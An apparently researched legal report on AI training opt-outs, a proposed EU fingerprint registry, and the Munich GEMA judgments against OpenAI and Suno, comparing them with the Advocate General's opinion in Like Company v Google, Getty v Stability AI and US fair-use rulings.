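A registry would suit societies better because it could connect an opt-out to the work itself. The Commission published a feasibility study on such a registry in July 2026. According to *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (Preiss, 2026), the study proposed starting with a pilot, with a central search tool linked to the industry or national bodies that handle registrations. A collecting society could plausibly be one of those bodies.

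The proposed system relies on fingerprints, which are short codes that software calculates from a file's content. As Kluwer Copyright Blog's *TDM registry* explains, the rights holder calculates a code for the work, creates a record in the registry and enters the opt-out. A developer who has obtained a file calculates its code in the same way and checks it against the registry. Stripping the metadata or renaming the file does not affect the code, which can also survive compression, cropping and minor edits. The opt-out would therefore cover the copy on the fan's blog, provided that its code matched the registered one. The rights holder could also change the opt-out later without altering any of the copies.

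Music societies would find it particularly hard to identify compositions by fingerprint, though lyrics should be easier. GEMA represents compositions, but an audio fingerprint comes from a recording. A new cover version of a GEMA song contains the same composition and may produce a quite different fingerprint. GEMA would therefore need fingerprints for every recording of every song, but record companies hold many of those files.

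False matches matter too, because developers process so many files. If a check wrongly matched one file in a thousand, a crawl of a billion files would exclude a million that nobody had reserved. Bitkom says the International Standard Content Code, the fingerprinting standard the study favours, is prone to false matches. The developer must also have the file to calculate its code, so this check can keep a work out of training but can't prevent the first download. The study describes a separate check for excluding whole websites before crawling.

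The registry would not decide who owns a work or sell licences, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*. STM, an association of academic publishers, objected in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that the registry would be expensive and would not resolve doubts about whether AI companies comply. The Commission has not committed to building it.

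### Do developers respect opt-outs?

The evidence on whether AI developers respect opt-outs consists more of complaints than measurements. Creative Commons told the Commission in October 2026 that developers do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt, but gave no figures. The Society of Audiovisual Authors reported that when its member societies contact AI companies, the companies either don't reply or say that the exception protects them. That report describes licensing talks and doesn't show whether crawlers collected works that had been opted out.

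In a question published by the Assemblée nationale, a French member of parliament asked the government how many opt-out notices collecting societies had sent to AI providers since 2023, and how many the providers had respected. She also asked whether the government would commission a count if it had none. The share of notices respected would be the best single test of repertoire-wide opt-outs. Website logs can show whether a crawler obeyed robots.txt, but not whether a developer removed a SACEM song it had copied from somewhere else.

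### Standard signals or prior consent?

Developers say they can only obey instructions that software can process on a very large scale. The Disruptive Competition Project gives the example of a site whose TDMRep setting reserves the rights to all data mining while its robots.txt file allows OpenAI's crawler. A crawler can't check with the site's owner which setting is right. The blog therefore argues that the EU should rely on robots.txt and on international work to improve it.

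A group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, has made slow progress on a common vocabulary for AI preferences. By December 2025 its draft defined only two terms, and neither was close to consensus, according to a piece for Open Future by one of the draft's editors. If developers follow only agreed standards, they may disregard authors' opt-outs until one exists.

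In *The Battle for Data*, Biga (2026), whose research Meta financed, makes the economic case against requiring prior consent. Biga estimates that by 2035 an opt-out system would preserve €942 billion in potential extra EU output compared with an opt-in system. The estimate assumes that opt-in would substantially slow AI development because too many owners could each refuse. That worry is strongest when every author negotiates alone. A blanket licence replaces thousands of negotiations with one, and a German society can't normally refuse to grant it. But much of the web consists of forum posts, company pages and amateur writing that no society represents, so collective licences would not remove the whole burden.

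Collecting societies argue that opt-outs place the burden on rights holders when it should fall on developers. The Society of Audiovisual Authors says that robots.txt leaves the whole burden with rights holders and does not adequately reserve their works. It wants the EU to confirm that a reservation written in ordinary language is valid, and to set up an expert group of developers and rights holders. Under its proposal, if the group found no solution within six months, developers would again have to ask rights holders first.

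In December 2024 the British government favoured an exception with opt-outs, much like the EU's. Respondents objected that individual creators could not reserve their rights across every platform and copy, and the government shelved the plan while it gathered more evidence. The EU is reviewing its directive, and in September 2026 the Commission opened a consultation that covered the use of copyrighted works in AI and ran until 3 November.

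## What did GEMA prove against OpenAI and Suno?

The same chamber of the Munich regional court decided GEMA's lawsuits against OpenAI and Suno. Both companies accepted that the songs in question were in their training data, so GEMA could focus on showing that the finished models still contained them. Neither lawsuit depended on GEMA's opt-out.

### Nine lyrics in ChatGPT

The judgment of 11 November 2025 against OpenAI concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, among them Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Rolf Zuckowski's children's song "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei". According to LG München I, GEMA's lawyers used simple questions, asking ChatGPT for the lyrics of a song, then for its chorus, first verse and second verse. They used GPT-4 and custom chatbots built on GPT-4o, without web search, so that ChatGPT could not look the words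 up. It produced recognisable versions of all nine lyrics, with some errors and invented lines.

The lawyers had set up the custom chatbots as lyrics experts that knew every song and could reproduce it correctly and completely. OpenAI argued that this setup, together with repeated testing, had provoked the outputs. To show that a user can make a chatbot produce almost anything, OpenAI wrote a riddle of 13 tasks, such as finding another word for "without breath" and multiplying six by six. The combined answers included lines from "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". The court thought the riddle supported GEMA's case, because OpenAI had needed so much steering to get those lines, while GEMA's questions had supplied little more than the title.

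Many of the outputs were short. On his blog TechnoLlama, the copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz counted 25 consecutive words from "36 Grad", just over 70 words from "Über den Wolken" and as few as 15 from some other songs. The court ruled out coincidence because of the length and complexity of the lyrics. Coincidence is an unlikely explanation for 25 words in the right order, but a short extract is weaker evidence for the court's further finding that training had transferred the lyrics completely into the model.

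### Why memorisation counted as copying

Under German case law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. OpenAI argued that its models contained no such fixation because their parameters reflected patterns learned from the whole dataset, and nobody could point to a record inside the model that held "Atemlos". It said that with every earlier technology, one could identify the data that represented the work, even if the data was in fragments.

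The court found it enough that the model could generate a sequence of words in which people would recognise the lyrics, and did not require an identifiable record of them. An MP3 file omits much of the original sound, and some JPEG files spread the information about an image across the file, but both can be copies. The user needed a screen, a chatbot and a simple question to make the lyrics perceptible, but the law has long accepted that a copy may need a device to play it.

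The court did not decide how memorisation works technically, but it mentioned that researchers suspect a text is more likely to be memorised if it appears many times in the training data. GEMA had chosen some of the best-known songs in Germany, so its victory does not show that ChatGPT has memorised the work of a typical GEMA member.

### Why the mining exception did not protect OpenAI

The court divided the life of a model into three phases. In the first, the developer collects works and converts them into a machine-readable format. In the second, the developer trains the model on them. In the third, people use the model.

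The court considered that the text and data mining exception covers copies made in the first phase, because they only prepare for the analysis. The analysis itself takes information that copyright does not protect, such as grammar and common word combinations. Memorisation happens in the second phase and leaves a copy of the work in the model. That copy serves no further analysis, so the exception does not cover it. The court also refused to extend the exception by analogy, because authors would then have lost control of their works without payment.

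GEMA's press release on the judgment, *Europe’s first landmark ruling on AI*, described the result more broadly, saying the court had clearly held that OpenAI needed rights to the lyrics to train and operate ChatGPT. But the court had expressly noted that copies made to prepare the training data were not part of the case. *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, also concluded that the ruling had not clearly settled the legal status of acts directly connected with training.

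One passage does support GEMA's broader reading. The court wrote that if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception does not cover training on protected works. OpenAI had itself argued that it could not completely prevent its models from reproducing training data, and that a trained model could not unlearn a particular text. Guadamuz objected that the court seemed to assume models always memorise, when they only sometimes do. The same judges acknowledged in the Suno judgment that not all models memorise their training data. A developer that trains in Europe may therefore need good evidence that its precautions against memorisation work.

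The court rejected OpenAI's other defences more easily. OpenAI claimed the privileges of a research organisation, but the law grants these to a commercial body only if it reinvests all its profits in research or has a state-recognised public mission, and OpenAI asserted neither. It also argued that the lyrics were an insignificant part of a huge dataset, but the exception for incidental material applies only when there is a main work, and OpenAI had not explained why a dataset should count as one. The court also rejected the argument that rights holders had consented by putting the lyrics online, because they did not have to expect this kind of use.

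### Who was responsible for the output?

OpenAI argued that the user makes the copy on the screen, because the user's question starts the process and largely determines the answer. The court held OpenAI responsible because the company controlled the process. A user can take over control by provoking an infringing output, but not by asking a simple question.

According to Guadamuz's blog TechnoLlama, the court contrasted ChatGPT, which OpenAI designed and ran as a business, with the internet radio recorders in older German cases, which were neutral tools for private copying. Guadamuz strongly disagreed with the court on this point. The user has no influence on whether the model has memorised a song, and only OpenAI can stop it from answering, although the user chooses which song to ask for and OpenAI cannot know the request in advance.

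The court dismissed only one of GEMA's claims against OpenAI (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). GEMA had argued that ChatGPT violated the original lyricists' personality rights, which in German law protect a person's identity and reputation, by presenting altered lyrics as their work. GEMA had to pay 20% of the costs.

### Six songs and 338 prompts

The Suno case was harder to prove because two pieces of music can resemble each other without either being a copy. According to the judgment of 31 July (LG München I, 2026), GEMA asserted rights in the melody, harmony, rhythm and arrangement of six works, but not in their lyrics. The case covered versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's generator.

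GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics, the title and a short description of the style. They gave no instructions about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. They then repeated the same prompt, in one case 176 times.

| Song | Style in the prompt | Identical prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager | 176 |
| "Big in Japan" | 80s, Synth pop, male voices | 124 |
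| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, Disco, Electronic, Soul, Funk | 14 |
| "Forever Young" | 80s, Synth pop, male voices | 12 |
| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus) | Latino Pop | 4 |

Suno produces two recordings for each prompt, so the 338 prompts would have given GEMA 676 recordings to choose from. GEMA told the court that, for each song, it had selected the output that documented the infringement most strikingly. It also said that its other prompts had produced infringing outputs. GEMA made 176 attempts for "Atemlos", but if its other prompts also worked, the success rate was not one in 176.

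### How the court inferred that Suno's model contained the songs

Suno first denied that the songs were protected. The judges played them in court, considered both sides' expert reports and did their own musical analysis, without appointing an expert of their own. They accepted that parts of "Rasputin" closely resemble a Turkish folk song, but the writers had created something new by adding a chorus, which the folk song lacks. Suno's own expert had found original elements in several of the songs.

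The judges then compared the songs with the outputs. According to PPC Land, they looked at details such as alternating bass figures and the replacement of a major sixth with a minor one, and decided that listeners would still recognise the originals. The outputs did not have to match the songs exactly. The court concluded that the model had memorised the songs, because they were in the training data and the prompts contained no musical instructions.

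Suno objected that its parameters had too little space to store even 1% of the training data, and that GEMA had not explained why the model would have kept these six songs. The model could still have memorised a small number of works. Hits are plausible candidates because they circulate in many recordings and covers.

Suno's stronger objection was that the prompts narrowed the choices so much that similar music could emerge from general patterns. The prompts supplied a title, a genre and lyrics, which fix the number of syllables and suggest where the stresses fall. GEMA replied that lyrics influence only the stress of the syllables and leave the composer a great deal of freedom.

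Chance alone is a poor explanation, as a rough calculation shows. A phrase of eight notes, each chosen at random from a seven-note scale, has 7⁸ possible forms, or about 5.8 million. With the 352 recordings that 176 prompts produce, the chance of hitting one particular phrase would be about 1 in 16,000. The true chance is higher, because real melodies are much less random and a model trained on pop music will produce common phrases more often. But GEMA needed recognisable similarities across longer passages, and it obtained them for all six songs, in one case with only four prompts.

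The repetition still weakens the evidence, because GEMA showed the court the closest match it had found for each song, which reveals little about Suno's usual output. A better test would have put the same lyrics into a similar model that had never trained on the songs, but only a developer could easily run it. The court held that repeating a simple, open-ended prompt did not steer the music. In *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the law firm Morrison Foerster expects this finding to be a focus of any appeal.

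The copy also had to be in Germany for German law to apply to it. Suno had trained its model in the US, but it kept the model on servers in Germany to serve German users quickly. The court therefore treated the model on those servers as a copy of the songs located in Germany.

### Stream-ripping and lawful access

Suno got its recordings from YouTube, which uses two addresses for each audio or video file. Viewers see the page's address, while a frequently changing algorithm generates a hidden address for the file itself. This system, called the rolling cipher, is meant to let people stream a song without downloading it. Suno circumvented it and saved the streams as permanent files.

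The court again held that the text and data mining exception does not cover memorised copies. It also rejected the exception for an independent reason, that Suno had never had lawful access to the recordings. Suno pointed out that anyone can listen to the songs on YouTube, and argued in the part of the case governed by US law that the cipher controls copying rather than access. But permission to stream a song does not allow someone to break a technical barrier and keep the file.

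This second reason could be more useful to societies than the first, because memorisation only helps with works that a model can reproduce. Unlawful access defeats the exception for every work a developer obtained that way, including songs that leave no trace in the output. A society would need evidence of how the developer got its files, though Suno did not dispute this point here.

The court also found that YouTube had reserved its content from data mining through its robots.txt file, its ban on scraping and the cipher. Suno had argued that YouTube, which held only non-exclusive licences, could not opt out for the rights holders. The court put the burden on Suno to show where each work came from and whether that source carried a reservation.

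Suno's last defence under EU law was that a developer meets its copyright obligations by publishing the summary of training content that the AI Act requires. According to Morrison Foerster, the court replied that the summary is supposed to help rights holders enforce their rights and does not replace a licence.

### How a Munich court came to judge training in the US

Suno's training copies were all in the US, unlike the model on the German servers. A German court would not normally hear a claim about copying that took place entirely abroad, so GEMA relied on section 131 of the Collecting Societies Act for this claim, which it added during the lawsuit.

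Section 131(1) requires a society to sue either where the infringement happened or where the infringer is based. If several disputes with the same infringer would then go to different courts, section 131(2) allows the society to bring all its claims before one of them. The rule is older than the current act. In 1962 the government wanted to stop GEMA from using the courts in Berlin, where it was based, to sue every concert organiser, but without making lawsuits too difficult. Its example was an organiser who travels from town to town and infringes copyright in each one.

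The Munich court applied this rule to a company that had infringed copyright in two countries. Where no treaty applies, German courts generally decide whether they can hear an international case by using the rules that allocate cases within Germany. Suno argued that section 131(2) could not extend to events with no connection to Germany. The court answered that the wording requires only that the infringer be the same. In any case, it saw a sufficient connection because GEMA is based in Germany, most of the songwriters were German, and the training was closely linked to the infringements in Germany.

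Section 131, a rule for travelling concert promoters, is a weak basis for judging conduct in the US. The court defended using it on the ground that collecting societies are specially regulated, which keeps the rule from giving German courts excessive power. If this interpretation stands, it gives societies a procedural advantage over individual rights holders. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno*, another law firm's commentary, notes that publishers and record labels cannot use section 131. A songwriter who sued alone could not use it either.

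Having jurisdiction does not allow the court to enforce its judgment in the US. The judges noted that under international law a state may enforce judgments outside its own territory only if the other state consents.

### Fair use, decided in German

The court had jurisdiction, but it had to apply US law to copying in the US. It worked out that law from the US Copyright Act and American judgments, using the library of a Max Planck research institute in Munich, and declined to appoint an expert. The court decided all four fair use factors against Suno (SKW Schwarz, *GEMA v. Suno*, 2026).

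On the purpose and character of the use, the court found that Suno had not transformed the songs, because the outputs closely resembled them. It also treated circumventing the rolling cipher as a breach of US law and evidence of bad faith.

**Nature of the work.** Pop songs are creative works, and the outputs drew on their creative elements, not just on facts or ideas.

**Amount used.** Suno had copied complete recordings. US courts have allowed companies to copy whole programs to study how they work, but those copies stayed private. Suno's outputs made the music available to the public.

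The court thought Suno's music could replace the originals. It pointed to YouTube tutorials that teach people to make covers of well-known songs with Suno. It also placed the burden on Suno to prove there was no market harm.

Suno relied on *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which American courts had accepted that training language models on books was highly transformative. The Munich court distinguished both cases because neither had involved outputs that closely reproduced the books. It also cited the judge's remark in *Bartz* that the case would have been different if the outputs had infringed.

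The Munich court gave Suno's outputs a great deal of weight, using them to judge the purpose of the copying during training. Suno had copied millions of recordings, and GEMA had shown close matches for six songs. One could argue instead that the training served a new purpose overall and that the six outputs were separate infringements.

### Do the figures show market harm?

The court cited Suno's 2.21 million visitors in October 2024 to support its market finding. According to PPC Land, the court considered a significant market effect evident even if only one in four or one in 176 prompts produced a substantially similar piece.

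If each visitor entered one prompt, the lower rate would give:

2,210,000 ÷ 176 ≈ 12,557 close copies a month

At one in four, there would be 552,500. But GEMA's prompts contained the original lyrics. The calculation therefore assumes that every visitor pasted in the words of a protected song. Many people presumably use a music generator for their own lyrics, or just describe what they want. The result changes a lot if only some visitors behave as GEMA did:

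| Visitors who enter a protected song's lyrics | Close copies at 1 in 176 | Close copies at 1 in 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12,557 | 552,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 126 | 5,525 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13 | 553 |

These copies would be spread over every song that users tried, not just GEMA's six. A close copy also doesn't necessarily replace a purchase or a stream, since someone trying to recreate "Atemlos" may well listen to the original too.

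Other facts point towards more harm. Even a free account allows ten songs a day, which users can download and share. GEMA's true success rate may have been well above one in 176, because it said its other outputs infringed as well. It also cited forum and social media posts to show that people regularly enter original lyrics. Suno disputed this and said it had introduced a filter to block such lyrics, but GEMA replied that the filter did not exist when it sued. American courts also consider what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread, as the Supreme Court explained in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994).

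So a significant market effect is not evident from the visitor figure. To estimate one, the court would have needed to know how often users enter protected lyrics and what they do with the results, which Suno was better placed to show. The finding therefore depends mainly on the court's decision to put the burden of proof on Suno, and to a lesser extent on the tutorials.

### The claim that failed because of 176 prompts

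The number of prompts did count against GEMA on its claim that Suno made the songs available to the public. The right to make a work available applies when people can reach the work at a time and place of their choosing, and the court decided that a user who may need 176 attempts can't choose when to hear the song. GEMA had won on this right against OpenAI because ChatGPT gave the lyrics in reply to simple questions.

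GEMA lost little by this because it had asked the court to consider a broader right of communication to the public if the first claim failed, and the court accepted this alternative claim. It held that Suno infringed this right just by offering the model and the application to the public in Germany. It also attributed the outputs to Suno rather than its users, and denied Suno the protection that EU law gives companies that only host other people's content. Suno had to pay all the costs.

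### What the court ordered

OpenAI must stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its models and outputs. Suno must stop copying the six works for training in the US, storing them in its model in Germany, offering that model there, and producing and communicating altered versions of them. Each breach can lead to a fine of up to €250,000 or detention of up to six months.

The court applied the American test for injunctions to the training copies. Under that test, a court considers irreparable harm, whether money would be enough, the balance between the parties and the public interest. According to PPC Land, the court reasoned that German civil law also recognises equity, the body of fairness principles on which the test is based.

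The ban on outputs is easier to obey than the ban on memorised copies in the model. When Guadamuz asked ChatGPT for "Über den Wolken" after the judgment, it refused on copyright grounds. But a filter on outputs doesn't remove the memorised copy. If OpenAI is right that a model can't unlearn a text, the company would have to replace the model or get a licence. GEMA suggested retraining on properly deduplicated data.

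Both companies must also disclose how often and how extensively they used the works, and how much revenue they earned from them. For OpenAI's American company, the period starts with the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For Suno's infringements in Germany, it starts on 1 July 2023, while the order on US training has no starting date. Under American law, parties obtain such information through pre-trial discovery, which German procedure lacks, so the court relied on the German principle of good faith instead.

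The court declared both companies liable for damages but set no amount. In the Suno case, disclosure and damages cover only "Atemlos", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". GEMA did not seek either remedy for "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young". Those two songs have three writers, one of whom had not signed an AI agreement. Any co-author can seek an injunction alone, but the other two writers could not give GEMA exclusive AI rights in the songs without the third.

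GEMA can enforce the injunctions before the judgments are final if it first provides security in case a higher court overturns them. The security is €200,000 for each of the two injunctions against OpenAI and €150,000 for each of the four against Suno. Once a judgment is final, GEMA may publish that judgment's orders in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* at the losing company's expense.

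## Do the Munich rulings hold beyond Munich?

The Munich regional court's judgments bind only GEMA, OpenAI and Suno. Other German courts may disagree with them, and foreign courts don't have to consider them. Their value to other collecting societies depends on the appeals, the EU's Court of Justice, and whether judges elsewhere accept that a model can contain a copy of a song.

### Where the appeals stand

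OpenAI's appeal is still before the Munich Higher Regional Court. Suno had a month to appeal after receiving the full judgment of 31 July 2026. On 4 September, JASRAC listed the Suno judgment as a first-instance win for GEMA and mentioned no appeal.

An appeal court can reconsider the law and some of the evidence, such as what GEMA's prompts prove. The losing side may then be able to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which deals only with legal questions. Either court can ask the EU's Court of Justice to interpret the text and data mining exception, and if the answer is unclear, the last court to hear the case generally has to ask.

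The order on Suno's training in the US looks the most vulnerable. On TechnoLlama, Guadamuz calls the Suno judgment better argued than the one against OpenAI, but he doubts that the court's jurisdiction over American training will survive scrutiny. He also can't see an American court enforcing the order.

### The first generative AI case at the Court of Justice

The Court of Justice already has a case about generative AI, *Like Company v Google*. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini, and a Budapest court referred four questions to the Court, two of them about training. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the Court, delivered his opinion on how the judges should answer. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who are only beginning to deliberate, according to the Court's press release, *Comunicado de prensa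 n.º 155/26* (2026). Still, the Court often follows such opinions, according to *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) from the German trade site KIberblick. Before the opinion came out, the law firm Hannes Snellman expected a judgment in 2027.

Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the two training questions because he considers them hypothetical. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Like Company also confirmed at the hearing that it claims no copyright in the articles, according to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026). It relies instead on the press publishers' right, which is narrower than copyright. That right covers only the online use of press publications, and Szpunar doesn't regard training as an online use.

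Like Company's main example was Gemini's answer to a user who asked for a summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The answer is some evidence of how Gemini uses news sites to answer questions, but it provides very little evidence about its training data. In May 2025 the Wolters Kluwer blog post *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* had already called the link between the training questions and the facts "spurious at best".

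If the judges agree, they can decide the case without ruling on training. The German courts would then still have no binding answer, and the answer might have to come from one of GEMA's cases or from *Kneschke v LAION*.

To assist the Court, Szpunar nevertheless gave his views on training. He warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional and that he might refine them in later cases.

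### How the opinion compares with the Munich judgments

Szpunar and the Munich court agree on the most basic point, that training involves copying protected works and that a developer therefore needs either an exception or a licence.

The Munich court and Szpunar differ more on how far the exception goes. The court accepted it for copies that prepare the training data but refused it for memorised works. Szpunar concluded that the exception generally permits training. He also applied the three-step test from international copyright law, which requires that an exception be confined to special cases, not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and not unreasonably prejudice the rights holder. He found that training met all three conditions. Schrepel (2026) objects in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* that the opinion presumes publishers can bargain, although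 no competition authority has found that they can.

The two positions may still be compatible, since "as a rule" allows for cases where the exception doesn't apply. Open Future reads the OpenAI judgment as confirming that the exception covers training, provided the model doesn't memorise the works.

The hard case is a finished model that has memorised a song. In discussing whether training involves reproduction, Szpunar considers the trained model separately from the copies made before and during training. His questions at the hearing had suggested that he might regard a model's parameters as copies. Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?*, found that line of questioning "particularly problematic".

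GEMA would lose its claim over OpenAI's models if the Court of Justice held that a model can contain copies but that the exception covers them. It would still keep its claim over the lyrics that ChatGPT displayed.

The Suno judgment's finding on lawful access looks safer. According to KIberblick, Szpunar says that developers may not use obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or circumvent technical protection. Suno circumvented such protection when it got around YouTube's rolling cipher. If that finding stands, Suno can't rely on the exception, whatever the Court decides about memorisation.

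Szpunar also takes a fairly broad view of which opt-outs count. He accepts robots.txt and Google-Extended, Google's own opt-out setting. He would also accept a reservation in a website's terms, if current crawlers can reliably understand it. A crawler would still have to find GEMA's declaration, which is in ordinary prose, but the declaration would have a better chance under this test than under the Hamburg appeal court's, which looked at the technology of 2021.

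The opinion has a separate part on whether EU law can protect works against training outside the EU. GEMA's win against Suno doesn't depend on the answer, because the Munich court applied US law to the American training and German law to the model on German servers. Most other societies have more at stake, because a European opt-out does little to stop training in California if EU law doesn't apply to it.

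Szpunar's test for outputs is stricter than the Munich court's. As the CJEU summarises it, a chatbot's answer copies an article if it reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The Munich court asked only whether people would recognise the work. Someone who reads 25 words of "36 Grad" in ChatGPT will recognise the song but may well want the rest of it. The Munich court doesn't have to adopt Szpunar's test, though, because he was interpreting the press publishers' right, which protects the investment in a publication.

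Some scholars would prefer the Court to say as little as possible. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards "a licensing economy", in which mostly non-European multinationals sell AI as a service and authors still have no satisfactory answer on consent or pay. Collecting societies would dispute the point about pay, since their job is to distribute licence money to authors.

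### Why a London judge found no copies in a model

On 4 November 2025, one week before the OpenAI judgment, the High Court in London decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, had sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim over the training itself because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. The judge found that the model was not an infringing copy and dismissed this claim, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

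According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's commentary *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the judge adopted the experts' account that Stable Diffusion learns statistical patterns and does not store its training images. The LAION-5B dataset takes up about 220 terabytes, while the model's parameters take up 3.44 gigabytes, about 64,000 times less. Spread evenly over five billion images, the parameters would amount to less than one byte per image, too little to record the colour of one pixel in an ordinary photograph.

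But a model doesn't have to store the same amount of every picture. It could keep much of one that appears thousands of times in the data and almost nothing of the others. So the figures show that a model can't hold a copy of every picture, but it could still have memorised a few.

The evidence differed too. In London, expert evidence on how the model works supported Stability AI, while in Munich GEMA had recognisable lyrics produced by a chatbot that couldn't search the web. The English judge was also interpreting a particular phrase in a British statute. A British society with evidence like GEMA's would have a stronger case than Getty had, but it would first have to persuade a court that memorisation amounts to storing a copy.

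### Is memorisation really copying?

Most critics of the Munich judgments accept that models sometimes reproduce their training data, but disagree about what follows from it. Wyczik (2025), in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that memorisation is an accident. Developers train a model to learn general patterns, and anyone who wanted to store songs would choose a better method. He cites an estimate by Morris and colleagues that a language model can memorise roughly 3.6 bits for each of its parameters. A model with a billion parameters would therefore have room for:

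1,000,000,000 × 3.6 ÷ 8 = 450,000,000 bytes, or 450 megabytes

The training data may run to hundreds of gigabytes or several terabytes. Wyczik concludes that models can't store entire works word for word, but this doesn't follow for works as short as lyrics. A pop song's lyrics take up about two kilobytes as plain text, so 450 megabytes could hold the lyrics of about 225,000 songs. A real model needs most of that space for other things, but the nine lyrics in the OpenAI case would take up only about 18 kilobytes.

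According to Conventus Law, a legal news site, Suno's argument about limited capacity had the same weakness, because GEMA had never claimed that the model stored all its training data. Suno itself had described how a model retains popular songs because they appear so often in the data.

The court answered the argument about statistics by comparing the model to MP3 and JPEG files, which lose detail but are still copies. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court made the same comparison in the Suno case. In the OpenAI case, the court had found that the model copied the lyrics completely. The Suno judgment went further, Conventus Law explains, because it was enough for the model to keep a protected part of the music, since audio models discard detail by design.

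The comparison with an MP3 file is a good answer to the claim that a set of numbers can't be a copy, but it is less convincing as an account of how a model works. An MP3 file is made to store a particular song and plays that song every time. GEMA had to choose its version of "Atemlos" from the results of 176 prompts, and the parameters that produced it also help produce other music.

Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a two-part blog post, objects that nobody can read a song in a model's parameters. Its second part argues that most of GEMA's evidence shows only what users can get out of a neutral tool with very specific prompts. It says users should be mainly responsible, while providers should have to take reasonable precautions such as using filters and removing duplicates from the training data. The point about specific prompts fits some of the Suno evidence, but it fits the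 OpenAI case badly because GEMA's lawyers mostly just asked for a song's lyrics.

Wyczik proposes a narrower definition, under which a copy exists only if people can perceive it through normal use of the medium. Even this might not help OpenAI, since asking a chatbot for lyrics is a normal way to use it. Suno would do better, because few people paste in the complete lyrics of "Rasputin" to get a similar song. Guadamuz says much the same on TechnoLlama. He agrees that a model infringes copyright if it can substantially reproduce a work from its training data. But he wants courts to be suspicious of adversarial prompts, which are designed to produce an infringing result, and to look at how the public uses these models.

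Wyczik suggests better tests, which check how reliably a passage can be extracted, how long it is, and how much probability the model assigns to its exact words. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it gives the right word a high probability at each step through an unusual lyric, it has probably memorised the lyric, even if a filter stops users from seeing it. A society usually can't run this last test alone, because chatbot companies rarely reveal all these probabilities.

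Wyczik also sees a possible argument for OpenAI's appeal. An EU directive lets member states allow the incidental inclusion of a work "in other material". The Munich court rejected this defence because OpenAI had not shown that its dataset was itself a work. Wyczik points out that the English, French and German versions of the directive all refer to other material, not another work. OpenAI would still have to show that the German exception is equally broad, and that lyrics a chatbot recites on request are incidental. The IPKat, an intellectual property blog, notes an Advocate General's remark in a different case that incidental copies are still copies.

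### American judges looked at the outputs

Two federal judges in California ruled for AI developers in June 2025. Both cases were about books, and neither group of authors had shown that the chatbot gave users substantial passages from their books.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup assumed that Anthropic's language models had kept compressed copies of the authors' books, but still held that the training was fair use. Anthropic had put filters between the models and the public, and the authors did not allege that any infringing text had reached a user. Alsup treated the pirated books in Anthropic's permanent library separately, and the company later settled.

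The reasoning in *Bartz* is nearly the reverse of the Munich approach, under which a memorised copy inside a model infringes copyright even if nobody sees it. Suppose a model has memorised "Atemlos", but a filter blocks every attempt to extract it. The filter would help to make the training lawful under *Bartz*, but the developer would still be infringing under the Munich approach. GEMA would struggle to prove that infringement, though, because it inferred what was in the models from their outputs.

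In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta's expert could not get the Llama models to produce more than 50 words from any of the authors' books, even with prompts designed to extract them. Fifty words are a tiny part of a novel. In Munich, 25 words of "36 Grad" were enough, partly because a song has so few words. Lyricists may therefore find it easier than novelists to prove memorisation.

Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey*, but suggested that authors could win by arguing market dilution. Under this argument, a model might flood the market with competing works and reduce sales of the originals, even if none of its outputs copied them. The plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of this. Alsup had rejected a similar argument in *Bartz*, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces more competitors.

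The market dilution argument could matter more for music, because a generated track can compete with a human one for the same place on a playlist. The argument would also help songwriters whose work no model has memorised. But it is only a suggestion from one judge, and a collecting society would need figures on lost income to use it.

The Munich court ruled against Suno on fair use, but its reasoning leaves the defence open to some developers. Guadamuz explains on TechnoLlama that *Bartz* might still apply to a model that extracts statistical relationships without reproducing the works. However, neither *Bartz* nor *Kadrey* binds other American courts, and a judge could decide differently in a case involving a music generator and recognisable songs.

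### The lawsuits in Denmark and Canada

Two lawsuits will test whether other courts take a similar view of Suno. Koda sued in Denmark in November 2025, and SOCAN sued in Canada in September 2026. JASRAC's list, published in early September, recorded no judgment in either case. Both societies object to Suno's use of music without a licence, but they cannot rely on GEMA's win alone. They will have to prove their own rights in the songs and show what Suno did with them.

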